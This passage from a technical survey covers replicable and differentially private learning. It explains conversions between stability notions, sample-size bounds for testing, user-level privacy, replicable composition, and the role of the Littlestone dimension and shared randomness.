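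Larsen and colleagues prove the bound only for d ≥ 10^11 and for α, β and ρ up to 0.0001. Its constant is so small that the bound exceeds d/α only when d is above about 10^17, so it matters only in theory. For the same classes and distribution, they give an algorithm that needs (log|H|)^(3/2)/(ρα) examples, up to logarithmic factors. A stronger lower bound would therefore need different classes or a different distribution. They conjecture that the number of examples needed scales as 1/ρ for all finite classes, but are undecided whether the exponent of log|H| should be 3/2 or 2.

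The last line of Bun and colleagues' proof for the realizable case contains a slip. It omits the theorem's division of log²|H| by α, which gives a smaller bound that, for small α, would fall below the 2026 lower bound. The theorem as stated is consistent with that lower bound.

The extra cost comes from requiring identical outputs. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) relaxes this and allows the rules from two runs to differ on a small fraction γ of inputs. The number of examples is then linear in the VC dimension d:

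O( (d + log(1/min(ρ, β))) / (ρ² · min(α, γ)) ).

The algorithm first checks replicably whether some rule fits the data almost perfectly. If none does, it returns a fixed default. If one does, it runs an ordinary learner. Accurate rules are close to the true one, so they are also close to each other.

### Where the conversion is already optimal

The conversion turns a private algorithm that needs n₀ + a/ε samples into a replicable one that needs about n₀ + a²/ρ², because ε has to be about ρ/√m. The next table applies this to several tasks and compares the results with the best direct algorithms, ignoring logarithms.

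| Task | No stability | Conversion from privacy | Best direct algorithm, or lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| d coins, each to within α | 1/α² | d/(α²ρ²) | lower bound d/(α²ρ²) |
| Mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian | d/α² | d²/(α²ρ²) | lower bound d²/(α²ρ²) |
| Distribution over k items | k/α² | k²/(α²ρ²) | lower bound k² for constant α and ρ |
| Finite class, perfect labels | log\|H\|/α | log²\|H\|/(α²ρ²) | algorithm log²\|H\|/(αρ²) |
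| Testing a Gaussian mean | √d/α² | √d/(α²ρ²) | algorithm √d/(α²ρ) + √d/(αρ²) + 1/(α²ρ²) |

Bun and colleagues asked in 2023 whether about d samples, which are enough to estimate a Gaussian mean privately, are also enough to estimate it replicably. Hopkins and colleagues prove that they are not. Because α limits the Euclidean error of the whole estimate, each cell in the geometric proof must fit inside a ball of radius α. The cell's surface area is then at least of order d/α times its volume, compared with √d/α for the coins, and the same argument gives a lower bound of about d²/(α²ρ²) samples.

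They also show the converse. If d-dimensional space can be divided into small cells with little surface, one can estimate means replicably by rounding to a cell after a random rotation and shift. Cells with nearly the least possible surface exist, but all known ways to find the cell containing a given point take exponential time. The best efficient method in the paper needs nearly d³ samples instead of d².

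A bound for agnostic learning by Bun and colleagues implies that k samples are not enough to replicably estimate a distribution over k items to within total variation distance α, which settles a question they had listed as open. Let the items be pairs of a point and a label, with d = k/2 points. Choosing the likelier label for each point under the estimated distribution gives a rule whose error is at most 2α above the smallest possible. The estimator is therefore also an agnostic learner for the class of all labellings of d points, so it needs about d² = k²/4 samples, up to constants and logarithms.

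The conversion also does well at hypothesis selection, where the algorithm must choose one of k candidate distributions that is nearly as close as possible to the data's distribution. According to *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers*, the conversion needs about log²k/(α²ρ²) samples, which is close to the known lower bound. The paper's own direct method needs more samples, with log⁵k in place of log²k.

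### Where a direct algorithm wins

Algorithms designed directly for replicability improve on converted private ones mainly in how their sample size depends on α or ρ. In boosting, which combines many rules that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one, the improvement is in α. *Improved Replicable Boosting with Majority-of-Majorities* (Larsen, Mathiasen and Svendsen, 2025) gives a replicable method whose sample size grows like 1/α. Converting a known private boosting algorithm would give 1/α², along with a factor of 1/γ⁸, where γ is the amount by which each weak rule beats guessing.

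The clearest savings in ρ are in hypothesis testing. A uniformity test decides whether a distribution over k items is uniform or at total variation distance at least α from uniform. Without replicability, this takes on the order of √k/α² samples. When the distribution lies in between, either answer is acceptable, but a replicable test must still give the same answer on two samples.

As with any yes/no decision, one can make a test replicable by repeating it on fresh samples and comparing the share of "accept" verdicts with a shared random threshold, but this multiplies the sample size by 1/ρ². Liu and Ye (2024), in *Replicable Uniformity Testing*, reduce the cost to

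√k/(α²ρ) + 1/(α²ρ²),

up to logarithms. In their method, the random threshold applies to a statistic computed from the whole sample, and the choice of statistic turns out to matter.

The usual statistic is the number of matching pairs in the sample. For constant α, its average differs between the two cases by about m²/k, so two runs must agree to within about ρm²/k. However, if one item has a probability of about 1/√k, it appears about m/√k times, and the number of pairs it forms fluctuates by about (m/√k)^(3/2). Keeping this fluctuation below ρm²/k requires √k/ρ² samples, which is no improvement.

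Liu and Ye instead use the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution. A common item's count enters this statistic only linearly, so fluctuations in the count change it much less. If an item is so common that the statistic still varies too much, the statistic is also so large that the test rejects in every run.

They could prove that their bound is optimal only for tests that ignore the items' names and use only how often each item occurs. Two papers from 2025 removed this restriction. *Replicable Distribution Testing*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, also gives new tests of whether two distributions are equal and whether two variables are independent. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* shows that, for properties such as uniformity, any replicable test can be changed to ignore the names without needing more samples.

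That paper's lower bound uses a chain of about 1/ρ distributions, from the uniform distribution, which the test must accept, to one that it must reject. If samples from neighbouring distributions are hard to tell apart, the canonical verdict can differ between neighbours for only a fraction of coin strings of order ρ. If the constant in that fraction is small enough, the changes along the chain cannot add up to a switch from accepting to rejecting, so the sample must be large enough to distinguish neighbours. In each distribution, half the items have probability (1 + ξ)/k and half have (1 − ξ)/k, with ξ rising along the chain from 0 to about α in steps of about αρ. One step changes the expected number of matching pairs by at most about m²α²ρ/k, while chance variation is about m/√k. The two are equal when m is √k/(α²ρ).

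Letting the sample size vary saves more. Hopkins and colleagues decide whether a coin's bias is above a shared random threshold by flipping only until the answer is clear. This takes about 1/x² flips if the threshold is at distance x from the bias. Only a threshold within about ρ of the bias needs the full 1/ρ² flips, and the probability of drawing one is of order ρ. The average is then about 1/ρ flips, or 100 instead of 10,000 for ρ = 0.01. With the same idea, the average number of samples needed to lower ρ grows as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ² for any replicable algorithm.

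*On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* applies variable sample sizes to uniformity testing. With failure probability β, the average number of samples is of order

√k · log(1/β)/α² + √k/(αρ) + 1/(α²ρ).

The table compares the methods for a million items, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, with all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Uniformity test | Samples |
|---|---|
| Not replicable | 100,000 |
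| Repeated verdicts with a random threshold | 1,000,000,000 |
| Liu and Ye | 11,000,000 |
| Variable sample size, on average | 1,110,000 |

If ρ is at least as large as both α and 1/√k, the first term of the last formula is the largest. Apart from the factor log(1/β), the replicable test then needs at most a constant factor more samples on average than the ordinary test.

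## What can be built by converting back and forth?

Turning a private algorithm into a replicable one and then back into a private one takes about n² records, but the resulting algorithm can protect people much better than the original. Its privacy comes entirely from the final vote, which has its own ε and δ. The original algorithm's parameters only affect how often the voters agree.

### Protecting all of a person's records

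The usual definition of differential privacy, also called item-level privacy, limits the effect of changing one record on the output, but a phone or a hospital may hold thousands of records about the same person. If an algorithm has ε = 0.1 for one record, group privacy guarantees only ε = 100 for a person with 1,000 records, which is practically no protection. User-level privacy requires the (ε, δ) guarantee to hold when all of one person's records change at once.

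The vote across blocks achieves this if each person's data form one block, because replacing one person's data then changes only one vote. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi used this argument for PAC learning and asked whether it extends to other tasks, such as private regression. Bun and colleagues extended it to every statistical task with a finite outcome space, because any item-level private algorithm can be converted into the replicable algorithm that the argument needs. If the item-level algorithm needs n records, about log(1/δ)/ε people are enough, provided each has about n² records.

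For ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the simple selection rule has a threshold of about 29 votes. If 45 out of 50 people return the same output, the rule discards it with probability about 0.00014. So 50 people are enough, however complicated the task is. But for n = 1,000, each person needs on the order of a million records.

In the published version, every person runs the algorithm with about log(1/β) random strings and casts a vote for each, where β is the failure probability. One person can then change several votes, so the selection rule must use a smaller ε. If each person instead gets a single string, about the same number of people are needed when δ is below β, and each person needs fewer records by a factor of log(1/β).

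Anyone with n² records could have solved the task alone. The construction is meant to publish the answer for people with less data, without exposing those who have more.

### When each person has only a few records

Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023), in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, give a conversion that works for any number m of records per person. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an item-level algorithm that needs n records becomes a user-level one that needs

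1/ε + n/(ε · √m)

people. For n = 1,000, with ε also left out, the second term gives:

| Records per person | People | Records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Using more records per person reduces the number of people needed but increases the total number of records. At m = n², the second term is no larger than the first, and the result matches that of Bun and colleagues.

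The factor √m has the same origin as the √n in the max-information bounds, namely that the effects of independent records mostly cancel. Ghazi and colleagues prove that every (ε, δ)-private algorithm on n records is itself perfectly generalising with parameters

(β, O(ε · √(n · log(1/(βδ)))), O(nδ)),

as long as these are small. Cummings and colleagues had shown this only for pure privacy.

The proof first shows that the output distributions are close for at least half of all pairs of samples. It then uses an inequality of Talagrand to show that nearly every other pair can be turned into a pair in that half by changing about √(n · log(1/β)) records or fewer. Each changed record adds at most ε to the distance between the output distributions.

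To apply this to one person, hold everyone else's data fixed and replace that person's m records with m fresh ones. With m = 10,000 and ε = 0.001 per record, group privacy allows a total of 10, while a typical replacement costs about 0.1, times a logarithmic factor. But privacy also has to hold on untypical datasets. So the algorithm first tests whether the data are typical enough:

1. Draw a random number R between 0 and 2κ, where κ is of order log(1/δ)/ε.
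2. Look for R people whose removal leaves stable data, meaning that the output distribution hardly depends on which further 4κ − R people one removes.
3. If there is no such group, return nothing.
4. Otherwise pick one such group at random, remove more people at random until 4κ are gone, and run the item-level algorithm on everybody else's records.

One person's data can determine whether R or R + 1 removals are needed, and the randomness of R hides this. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6), the procedure discards 1,836 people, so it is no use for small groups. It is also very slow, because the test compares whole output distributions for an enormous number of subsets. When the original sample size depends on ε, the test also makes the privacy part of the sample-size bound grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Ghazi and colleagues think 1/ε is plausible but could not prove it.

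The saving of √m is not universal. For pure privacy and clean labels, the same paper changes the score in the exponential mechanism. It counts the people whose records a rule fails to fit perfectly, so one person can alter the score by 1 at most, instead of by m. The number of people needed is then, up to logarithms,

d/ε + d/(εαm),

where α is the allowed error and d is the probabilistic representation dimension, which determines how many records pure privacy needs. The second term falls in proportion to 1/m. However, the total never drops below d/ε, since pure privacy cannot use the voting shortcut.

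With noisy labels, even the best rule makes mistakes on many people's records. *Improved Bounds for Pure Private Agnostic Learning* (2024) therefore counts the people on whose records a rule makes more than t mistakes. A rule with excess error α makes αm more mistakes per person than the best rule, while the number of mistakes per person varies by chance by about √m. For small α, the share of people with more than t mistakes therefore rises by about α√m, so the factor √m returns.

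Both arguments require each person's records to be independent. In *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026), each person contributes a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A simple method in the paper adds Laplace noise of scale 4T/ε to the count of every transition, where T is the length of the sequence. Since the counts also grow in proportion to T, longer sequences don't reduce the number of people needed to offset the privacy noise.

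### Making δ as small as one likes

Subsampling can lower δ, but only in proportion to the increase in records, so making δ a million times smaller takes a million times as many records. For PAC learning, researchers already knew that one could do better in principle. A class has a private learner with a weak δ only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, and every such class has private learners for all smaller δ. But this argument doesn't construct the new learner from the old one, and its bound on the number of examples is a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height grows with n. In 2020, Bun, Livni and Moran asked for an explicit procedure for converting one learner into the other.

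Bun and colleagues provide one for every task with a finite outcome space. They start with ε = 0.1 and δ of order 1/n³, make the algorithm replicable with about n² records per run, and then take the vote. Each block now holds about n² records instead of n, so for a constant failure probability β the new algorithm needs about

n² · log(1/δ)/ε

records for any new ε and δ.

The next table compares the two methods for n = 1,000, a starting δ of 10^(−9) and ε = 0.1, with β constant and all hidden constants set to 1.

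| Target δ | Subsampling | Conversion and vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−12) | 10^6 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
| 10^(−18) | 10^12 | 4.1 × 10^8 |
| 10^(−30) | 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^8 |

For a modest reduction in δ, subsampling is the better choice, and it also lowers ε. The conversion needs a large fixed number of records to start with, but after that each additional n²/ε records (ten million here) divide δ by e, so it can make δ exponentially small in the number of records. With m records, subsampling can only reduce δ in proportion to 1/m.

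The conversion uses correlated sampling, so it is slow for large outcome spaces. Blanc and colleagues, who use this method to show that differential privacy satisfies their axioms, wrote in 2025 that they knew of no efficient version. The cryptographic barrier to making private algorithms replicable doesn't rule one out, because an efficient method might lower δ without first making the algorithm replicable. In the ciphertext task behind that barrier, the private algorithm already has δ = 0.

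### From clean labels to noisy ones

Real labels contain mistakes, so it is useful to convert learners for the realizable case into agnostic ones. Private versions of this reduction have existed since 2015. The one in Li, Wang and Ye (2025), *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, needs the fewest extra examples, about VC(H)/α² for any ε up to 1, where VC(H) is the VC dimension. Earlier methods needed 1/ε times as many because they used only a random subsample of the data, whereas this one uses all the data to estimate how good each candidate is. Agnostic learning takes about VC(H)/α² examples even without privacy, so noisy labels don't increase the number of examples needed for privacy.

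That last statement assumes that the points can come from any distribution. Often something is known about the distribution, and then the VC dimension can be a very poor guide to how hard learning is. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) recounts an example by Benedek and Itai in which the points are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1. One rule gives every number the label 1, and each of the others gives the label 1 to only finitely many numbers. A single example almost surely shows which kind is correct, and treating the second kind as "all 0" causes no error. But if the true rule is "all 1", every sample is also fitted by a rule that gives the label 1 to exactly the sampled numbers, and that rule is wrong almost everywhere else.

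So uniform convergence fails: however large the sample, some rule's error on it is far from that rule's true error. Reductions that depend on uniform convergence cannot handle such a class. The 2021 paper avoids it as follows:

1. Draw some unlabelled points.
2. Run the clean-label learner on every labelling of these points that a rule in H can produce.
3. Test all the resulting classifiers on fresh labelled examples and keep the best.

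One of the labellings comes from the best rule in H. That labelling has no noise relative to the rule, so the learner returns a classifier nearly as good as the rule itself. The fresh examples are used only to compare a finite list of candidates.

The difficulty under privacy is that n points can have up to 2^n labellings, so the procedure may use each person's record 2^n times. Known versions work if the unlabelled points are public. Bun and colleagues keep all the data private by applying the idea to a replicable learner, for which repeated use of a record is harmless:

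1. Make the private clean-label learner replicable, using subsampling and correlated sampling. It now needs about n² examples.
2. With fixed coins, run it on all labellings of a fresh set of points. Discard the classifiers that do clearly worse than the best one on fresh labelled examples. This gives a list.
3. Repeat step 2 with new data to get many lists, and use the replicable method for list heavy-hitters to return a classifier that appears on many of them.
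4. Run the whole procedure on separate blocks and take a private vote.
5. Repeat this about log(1/β) times and pick the most accurate result with the exponential mechanism.

Step 3 works because of the replicability from step 1. Whatever points the learner receives, labelling them with the best rule in H gives it clean data from the same distribution. The learner therefore usually returns the same canonical classifier, which appears on at least half of the lists. The other entries may differ between lists, but step 2 has removed the bad ones.

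The sample size depends on the number of labellings. Let L be the logarithm of the number of ways in which rules in H can label about n² points. The lists are then up to e^L long, so step 3 needs about L² of them. Each list takes n² points plus about L/α² labelled examples to test the candidates. Leaving out other logarithms, the total is

L² · (n² + L/α²).

The published theorem has n² where this formula has L² · n², apparently by oversight. The general bound is n⁶/α² either way, because L is at most of order n².

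Correlated sampling and the random order in step 3 need finite sets, so this version of the example has 10^30 points. Each rule labels either all of them 1 or at most 10^20 of them 1. The VC dimension is about 10^20, so for α = 0.1 a reduction with sample size VC(H)/α² would need 10^22 examples. But with clean labels, a (1, 0)-private learner needs only ten examples. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the number of ones and answers "all 1" if the result is above 5, which is wrong about 0.3% of the time. With n = 10, the bound n⁶/α² is 10^8.

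That is far less than 10^22, but a learner designed for this class would need only a few hundred examples. The procedure also runs the learner on an exponential number of labellings. It is mainly useful for proving that, over finite domains, private learning with noisy labels needs at most polynomially more examples than private learning with clean ones, even when the distribution comes from a restricted family.

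### Running many analyses together

Suppose a research team wants the results of k analyses to all replicate together. Each analysis has a 0.01-replicable algorithm that needs n records. If the team runs 100 such analyses and their failures to replicate are independent, at least one result will fail to replicate 63% of the time.

In 2023, Bun and colleagues compared two ways to combine k replicable analyses. The first makes each analysis k times more replicable, which multiplies the sample size by k² because sample size grows as 1/ρ². The second uses the vote to turn each analysis into a private one with ε of about 1/√k, which needs √k · n records. Under approximate privacy, the combined ε of k analyses grows only like √k, so the combination is private with constant ε. Converting it back to replicability squares the sample size, to kn². They asked whether kn records could be enough.

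Banihashem and colleagues prove in *Replicable Composition* that they are, up to logarithmic factors, if the team fixes all the analyses in advance and each has a finite outcome space. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on ρ.

| Method | Records | k = 100, n = 1,000 | k = 1,000, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each analysis more replicable | k²n | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
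| Detour through privacy | kn² | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| *Replicable Composition* | kn | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The detour through privacy beats the direct method only when there are more analyses than records per analysis.

The new method also takes a detour, but through perfect generalisation, because the way back to replicability then costs no extra records. It has three steps:

1. Convert every analysis into a perfectly generalising one with ε = ρ/√k. This multiplies its sample size by about 1/ε², so it needs nk/ρ² records. All k analyses can use the same ones.
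2. Combine them. The logarithms of the probability ratios partly cancel, as under privacy, so the combined ε is about √k · ρ/√k = ρ.
3. Draw all k answers at once by correlated sampling from their joint distribution. Two runs then disagree on any of the answers with probability of order ρ.

If the analyses need different numbers of records n₁, ..., n_k, the first step gives analysis i an ε of about ρ · √(n_i/(n₁ + ... + n_k)). After conversion, every analysis needs a sample of about the same size, and the total is (n₁ + ... + n_k)/ρ². For example, one analysis that needs a million records and 99 that need a thousand each would together need about 1.1 million, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ρ². Banihashem and colleagues also show that the sample size has to grow essentially linearly in both n and k.

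In the published conversion to perfect generalisation, the sample size grows like the fifth power of ln(1/δ), which is about 500,000 when δ = 10^-6. For k = 100, the theorem saves only a factor of 100 over the direct method, so the proved bounds give no practical advantage until k is much larger.

The failure probability also rises, from β₀ for each analysis to about k · √β₀ times a logarithm for the whole set. With k = 100, ρ = 0.01 and β₀ = 10^(−12), this is about 0.4% if the hidden constant is 1. The square root comes from the conversion to perfect generalisation, and the more careful count given earlier would remove it.

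Banihashem and colleagues reduce the number of records needed for a small β₀ by adding a check. A replicable algorithm produces an answer, an ordinary test checks it on separate data, and an ordinary algorithm takes over if the answer fails. Two runs seldom reach the last step, so they still usually agree. However, the test must not be sensitive to borderline answers. When the goal is to estimate an average within 2α, the replicable algorithm therefore has a target error of α, and the test accepts any answer within 1.5α of its own estimate, which is accurate to α/4. The test then accepts every answer within α of the true average and rejects every answer more than 2α away. Lowering β₀ adds only about log(1/β₀)/α² records, whatever ρ is.

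The theorem gives an algorithm that estimates the biases of k coins, each to within α, from k/(α²ρ²) records, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound by Hopkins and colleagues. Earlier algorithms used the same number of records, but their methods were specific to this problem.

### When each analysis depends on the last

All the analyses must be known before the method returns any answer, because the third step draws the answers jointly. The second step does not have this restriction, since Banihashem and colleagues prove that perfect generalisation combines just as well when each analysis depends on earlier outputs. Their proof repairs a gap in an earlier one by Bassily and Freund. But if the algorithm has to draw each answer before it receives the next analysis, two runs can disagree on each answer separately with probability of order ρ/√k. Over k analyses this can add up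 to ρ · √k, which is ten times the target ρ when k = 100.

No other method avoids the problem when each round brings fresh data, possibly from a new distribution, because the earlier lower bound of order nk² applies. For k = 100 and n = 1,000, the bound comes to ten million records, the same number that direct amplification needs.

The lower bound uses the task of deciding whether a coin's bias is above or below 1/2 by a margin τ, which takes n of order 1/τ² flips. Each of the k rounds has a new coin with a randomly chosen bias. If the algorithm gets m flips per round and its internal randomness is fixed, either it is often wrong or two runs disagree in a given round with probability at least of order 1/(τ√m). The biases are independent, so the probability that the runs disagree in some round grows to about k/(τ√m). Keeping this below a small constant requires m of order k²/τ², or nk².

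Two runs that have given identical answers so far may still have stored different data. In the next round they are then in effect two different algorithms, so the bound for a single algorithm doesn't apply to them. The proof therefore adds a hypothetical third run, which the paper calls a phantom run, with the same history as the second run but fresh flips in the current round. The bound does apply to the second and third runs, so they must sometimes disagree. Whenever they do, at least one of them also disagrees with the first run. Since the second and third runs are equally likely to disagree with the first, the first and second runs disagree at least half as often as the second and third.

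## How far does the equivalence reach beyond these four notions?

Computer scientists have defined many other kinds of stability. For PAC learning, they have worked out how most of these compare by asking which classes of rules have a stable learner at all. For general statistical tasks, a 2025 theorem covers every privacy measure that satisfies four axioms.

### Which classes have a stable learner?

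How far the equivalence reaches depends on the Littlestone dimension. The definition uses complete binary trees in which each internal node holds a point and has two branches, labelled 0 and 1. A class H shatters such a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in H gives all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters. An adversary can force an online learner to make one mistake per level of a shattered tree, because whichever label the learner predicts at a node, the opposite label is still possible.

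For threshold functions on a million ordered points, the deepest such tree is a binary search with 19 levels. On the real line there is no limit to the depth, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Global stability, which requires some classifier to appear with probability at least η without shared coins, connects this dimension to privacy. The chain of results is:

1. If a class has an approximately private learner with small enough δ, its Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon and colleagues proved this in 2019.
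2. If the dimension is finite, the class has a globally stable learner. This is the 2020 result of Bun, Livni and Moran.
3. A globally stable learner yields a replicable one. Kalavasis and colleagues run it many times, replicably find the short list of classifiers that appear often, and replicably choose an accurate one from the list.
4. A replicable learner yields a private one, by the vote across blocks.

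So the same classes are learnable privately, replicably and online. This holds over every domain, including uncountable ones, where nobody knows a general conversion from privacy to replicability. Kalavasis and colleagues get TV-indistinguishable learners from private ones in the same way, since a ρ-replicable algorithm is also ρ-TV-indistinguishable.

The proof of step 2 starts from an online learner that makes at most d mistakes. After d mistakes the learner must have identified the true rule, since otherwise an adversary could force another mistake. So if it often makes d mistakes on a random sample, its output is often the true rule. If it usually makes d − 1 mistakes instead, the procedure runs it on two independent samples. If the two outputs often agree, some classifier must be a frequent output. If they differ, the procedure picks a point where they differ and guesses its label by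 flipping a coin. When the guess is right, one of the two runs was wrong about that point, and giving that run the labelled point causes its dth mistake. If the learner usually makes fewer than d − 1 mistakes, the procedure has to combine more samples and more guesses, and every guess must be right, so the frequency η in the proof is doubly exponentially small in d. According to *Replicability and stability in learning*, later ideas improve it to 2^(−O(d²)).

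Like the older argument for lowering δ, this route is non-constructive, because it builds the new learner from the class and never runs the original private learner. Even if the original learner is very weak, with ε = 0.1, δ = 1/(n² log n) and accuracy barely better than guessing, the new one can be made arbitrarily accurate and stable.

The drawback is the new learner's sample size, which under a standard assumption is polynomial in the Littlestone dimension. That dimension can be enormous compared with the n examples that the private learner needed. For thresholds on N ordered points, the dimension is about log₂ N, while private learning takes only a power of log\* N examples, where log\* N is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied to bring N down to 1. For N = 2^65536, the dimension is 65,536 and log\* N is 5. Because of this gap, the sample bound is a tower of exponentials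 when written in terms of n.

The conversion through max-information needs about n² records whatever the dimension, and it is not limited to PAC learning. The route through Littlestone dimension should extend to classification with more than two labels, but Kalavasis and colleagues found regression harder. Private regression implies that a suitable dimension is finite, but they did not know how to get a globally stable algorithm from that.

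### Two families of stability notions

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) compares many more definitions of stability. It calls two definitions weakly equivalent if every class that has a PAC learner stable in one sense also has one stable in the other, and vice versa. The two learners may be unrelated, and one may need far more examples than the other.

Most of the definitions compare the learner's output distribution on a sample with a fixed reference distribution, called the prior. In perfect generalisation, for example, the prior is the simulator Sim_D. Moran and colleagues sort the definitions by whether the prior may depend on the population D or must be the same for every population.

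KL-stability exists in both versions. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a prior P is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over h drawn from Q. A learner is KL-stable if this divergence grows more slowly than the sample size m, on all but a vanishing fraction of samples. By the PAC-Bayes theorem, a small divergence prevents overfitting. With 10,000 examples and a divergence of 20 nats, a learner's true error exceeds its error on the sample by at most about 4 percentage points, with probability at least 0.999.

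| | The prior may depend on the population | One prior for all populations |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | approximate privacy, global stability, KL-stability, mutual-information stability, replicability, TV-indistinguishability | pure privacy, KL-stability, Rényi stability, one-way perfect generalisation with δ = 0 |
| Condition for a stable learner | finite Littlestone dimension | finite fractional clique dimension |
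| Finite classes | learnable | learnable |
| Lines in finite planes (described below) | learnable | not learnable |
| Thresholds on the real line | not learnable | not learnable |

Mutual-information stability requires the mutual information between the sample and the output to grow more slowly than the sample size m. This mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the output distribution on a sample and the output distribution averaged over all samples. The averaged distribution is a prior that depends on the population. Pradeep, Nachum and Gastpar (2022) show that every class of Littlestone dimension d has a learner whose output has at most 2^d + log₂(d + 1) + 4.6 bits of mutual information with the sample, however large the sample is.

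Moran and colleagues place replicability and TV-indistinguishability in the first family when the domain is countable, and max-information and one-way perfect generalisation when it is finite. Weak equivalence is trivial over a finite domain, because every class is then finite and finite classes have stable learners of all these kinds. The conversions with explicit sample counts are more informative there. Combined with the theorem for countable domains, these conversions also extend the equivalence to max-information and one-way perfect generalisation over countable domains.

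The definition of pure privacy doesn't include a prior, but we can construct one using group privacy. We can use the learner's output distribution on a fixed dataset of m records as the prior. On any other dataset of m records, each output is at most e^(mε) times as likely as under this prior. If the learner uses only a random √m of its m records, ε falls to the order of 1/√m, so the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is at most of order √m, which grows more slowly than m. The prior doesn't depend on the population because the dataset is chosen in advance. This argument fails when δ is above zero, because δ adds up as the m records are changed.

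Moran and colleagues prove a stronger bound, of order log m, using a different learner that draws rules from a suitable prior until one fits the whole sample. They also show how to boost KL-stability with a fixed prior. They start with a learner that is only slightly better than guessing and has bounded divergence, then take a majority vote of about log m runs on small, carefully chosen subsamples. The resulting learner fits every example and has a divergence of order log m.

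### A class that separates the two families

The fractional clique dimension of H is defined by a game. One player picks a distribution over rules, and the other picks a distribution over samples of m examples that some rule in H fits. The first player wins if a rule drawn from the first distribution fits every example in a sample drawn from the second. The dimension is the largest m for which the first player's best chance of winning is exactly 2^(−m). Alon, Moran and colleagues proved in 2023 that either the first player can win with probability at least 1/p(m) for some polynomial p, and H has a purely private learner, or the first player's best chance is exactly 2^(−m) for every m, and H has none.

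This makes it easy to check that a class of lines has an approximately private learner. For a prime q, let the plane consist of the q² pairs of whole numbers modulo q, and let a line be the set of solutions to a linear equation. The domain contains one such plane for every prime. Each rule in the class labels the points of one line 1 and all other points 0. An online learner can predict 0 on each new point until it has seen two different points labelled 1, which determine the line. It makes at most two mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 2 and the class has an approximately private learner.

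Now pick a large q and a random line in that plane. Let each example be, with equal probability, a random point on the line with label 1 or a random point off the line with label 0. Suppose some fixed rule labels a fraction s of the plane 1. In a large plane, it also labels close to a fraction s of most lines 1. It is therefore right about a random example with probability of about

s/2 + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2,

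and it fits m examples with probability of about 2^(−m). Drawing the rule at random doesn't help, so the class has no purely private learner.

An approximately private algorithm succeeds on these samples. Nearly all blocks of 20 examples contain two different points of the line, so they yield the same line, and private selection returns it.

### How many random bits does stability need?

The rounded coin estimate needed a shared random offset to be replicable, and no deterministic algorithm could have matched it. If one distribution changes gradually into another for which different outputs are acceptable, the most common output has to change somewhere on the way, and at that point two outputs are about equally common. *Replicability and stability in learning* shows that global stability is therefore at most 1/2, apart from trivial cases.

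The paper proves that the best global stability for a class is exactly 1/L, where L is the smallest number for which some learner, on every population, nearly always returns one of L classifiers. These classifiers may depend on the population but not on the sample. For thresholds on any finite set of at least four points, L is 2. For the class of all 2^d ways to label d points, L is d, so the best global stability is only 1/d. The proof that L is at least d uses a topological fixed-point theorem to find a population on which many outputs have comparable probability. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) refines the relation for a fixed error α, using L(α), the list length at that error. The best global stability is at least 1/L(α) at error α and at most 1/L(α) at error α/3.

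In *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, Hopkins and Moran (2025) bound the number of shared random bits needed to get past the limit of 1/2 for every statistical task. An algorithm's stability is the probability that two runs on independent samples agree. Let η be the best stability that deterministic algorithms can approach for the task. Then the number of shared bits needed for agreement with probability above 1/2 is between log₂(1/η) and log₂(1/η) + 1, up to rounding to whole bits. For ρ-replicability, log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough.

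Suppose η = 1/4. The algorithm runs the deterministic one many times, records how often each output appears, and sets eight closely spaced thresholds just below 1/4. It uses three random bits to choose one threshold, then returns the first output, in a fixed order, whose frequency exceeds that threshold. At most four outputs can have a frequency near 1/4 or higher. The most common one lies safely above all the thresholds, and each of the other three can be too close to at most one threshold. So at least five of the eight thresholds are safe, and two runs agree with probability about 5/8 or more.

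In the other direction, suppose an algorithm uses ℓ shared bits and two runs agree more than half the time. Then for each population, at least one of the 2^ℓ strings has an output that appears more than half the time. An algorithm that picks a string at random and takes a majority vote over many samples returns this output with probability close to 2^(−ℓ). Hopkins and Moran then remove the remaining randomness while preserving this probability, so η is at least about 2^(−ℓ).

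For all labellings of 1,000 points and a small enough error, η is 1/1,000. Replicating with probability above 1/2 therefore takes 10 or 11 shared bits, and 0.01-replicability takes at most 17. A research team would need to publish only those 17 bits with its code, whereas correlated sampling would need a shared list of about 2^1000 random classifiers. But the 17-bit method must measure frequencies very precisely, and its sample size is a high power of 1/η. Hopkins and Moran know of no general method that saves both bits and samples.

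### Random bits for privacy

Private algorithms can need a great many random bits. Hopkins and Moran cite an estimate that the US Census used more than 90 terabytes of them. The algorithm needs its own random bits and can't rely on the randomness of the sample, because privacy must also hold on datasets that are not random samples.

Starting from a deterministic algorithm with stability η, Hopkins and Moran construct an (ε, δ)-private one that uses

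log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ)

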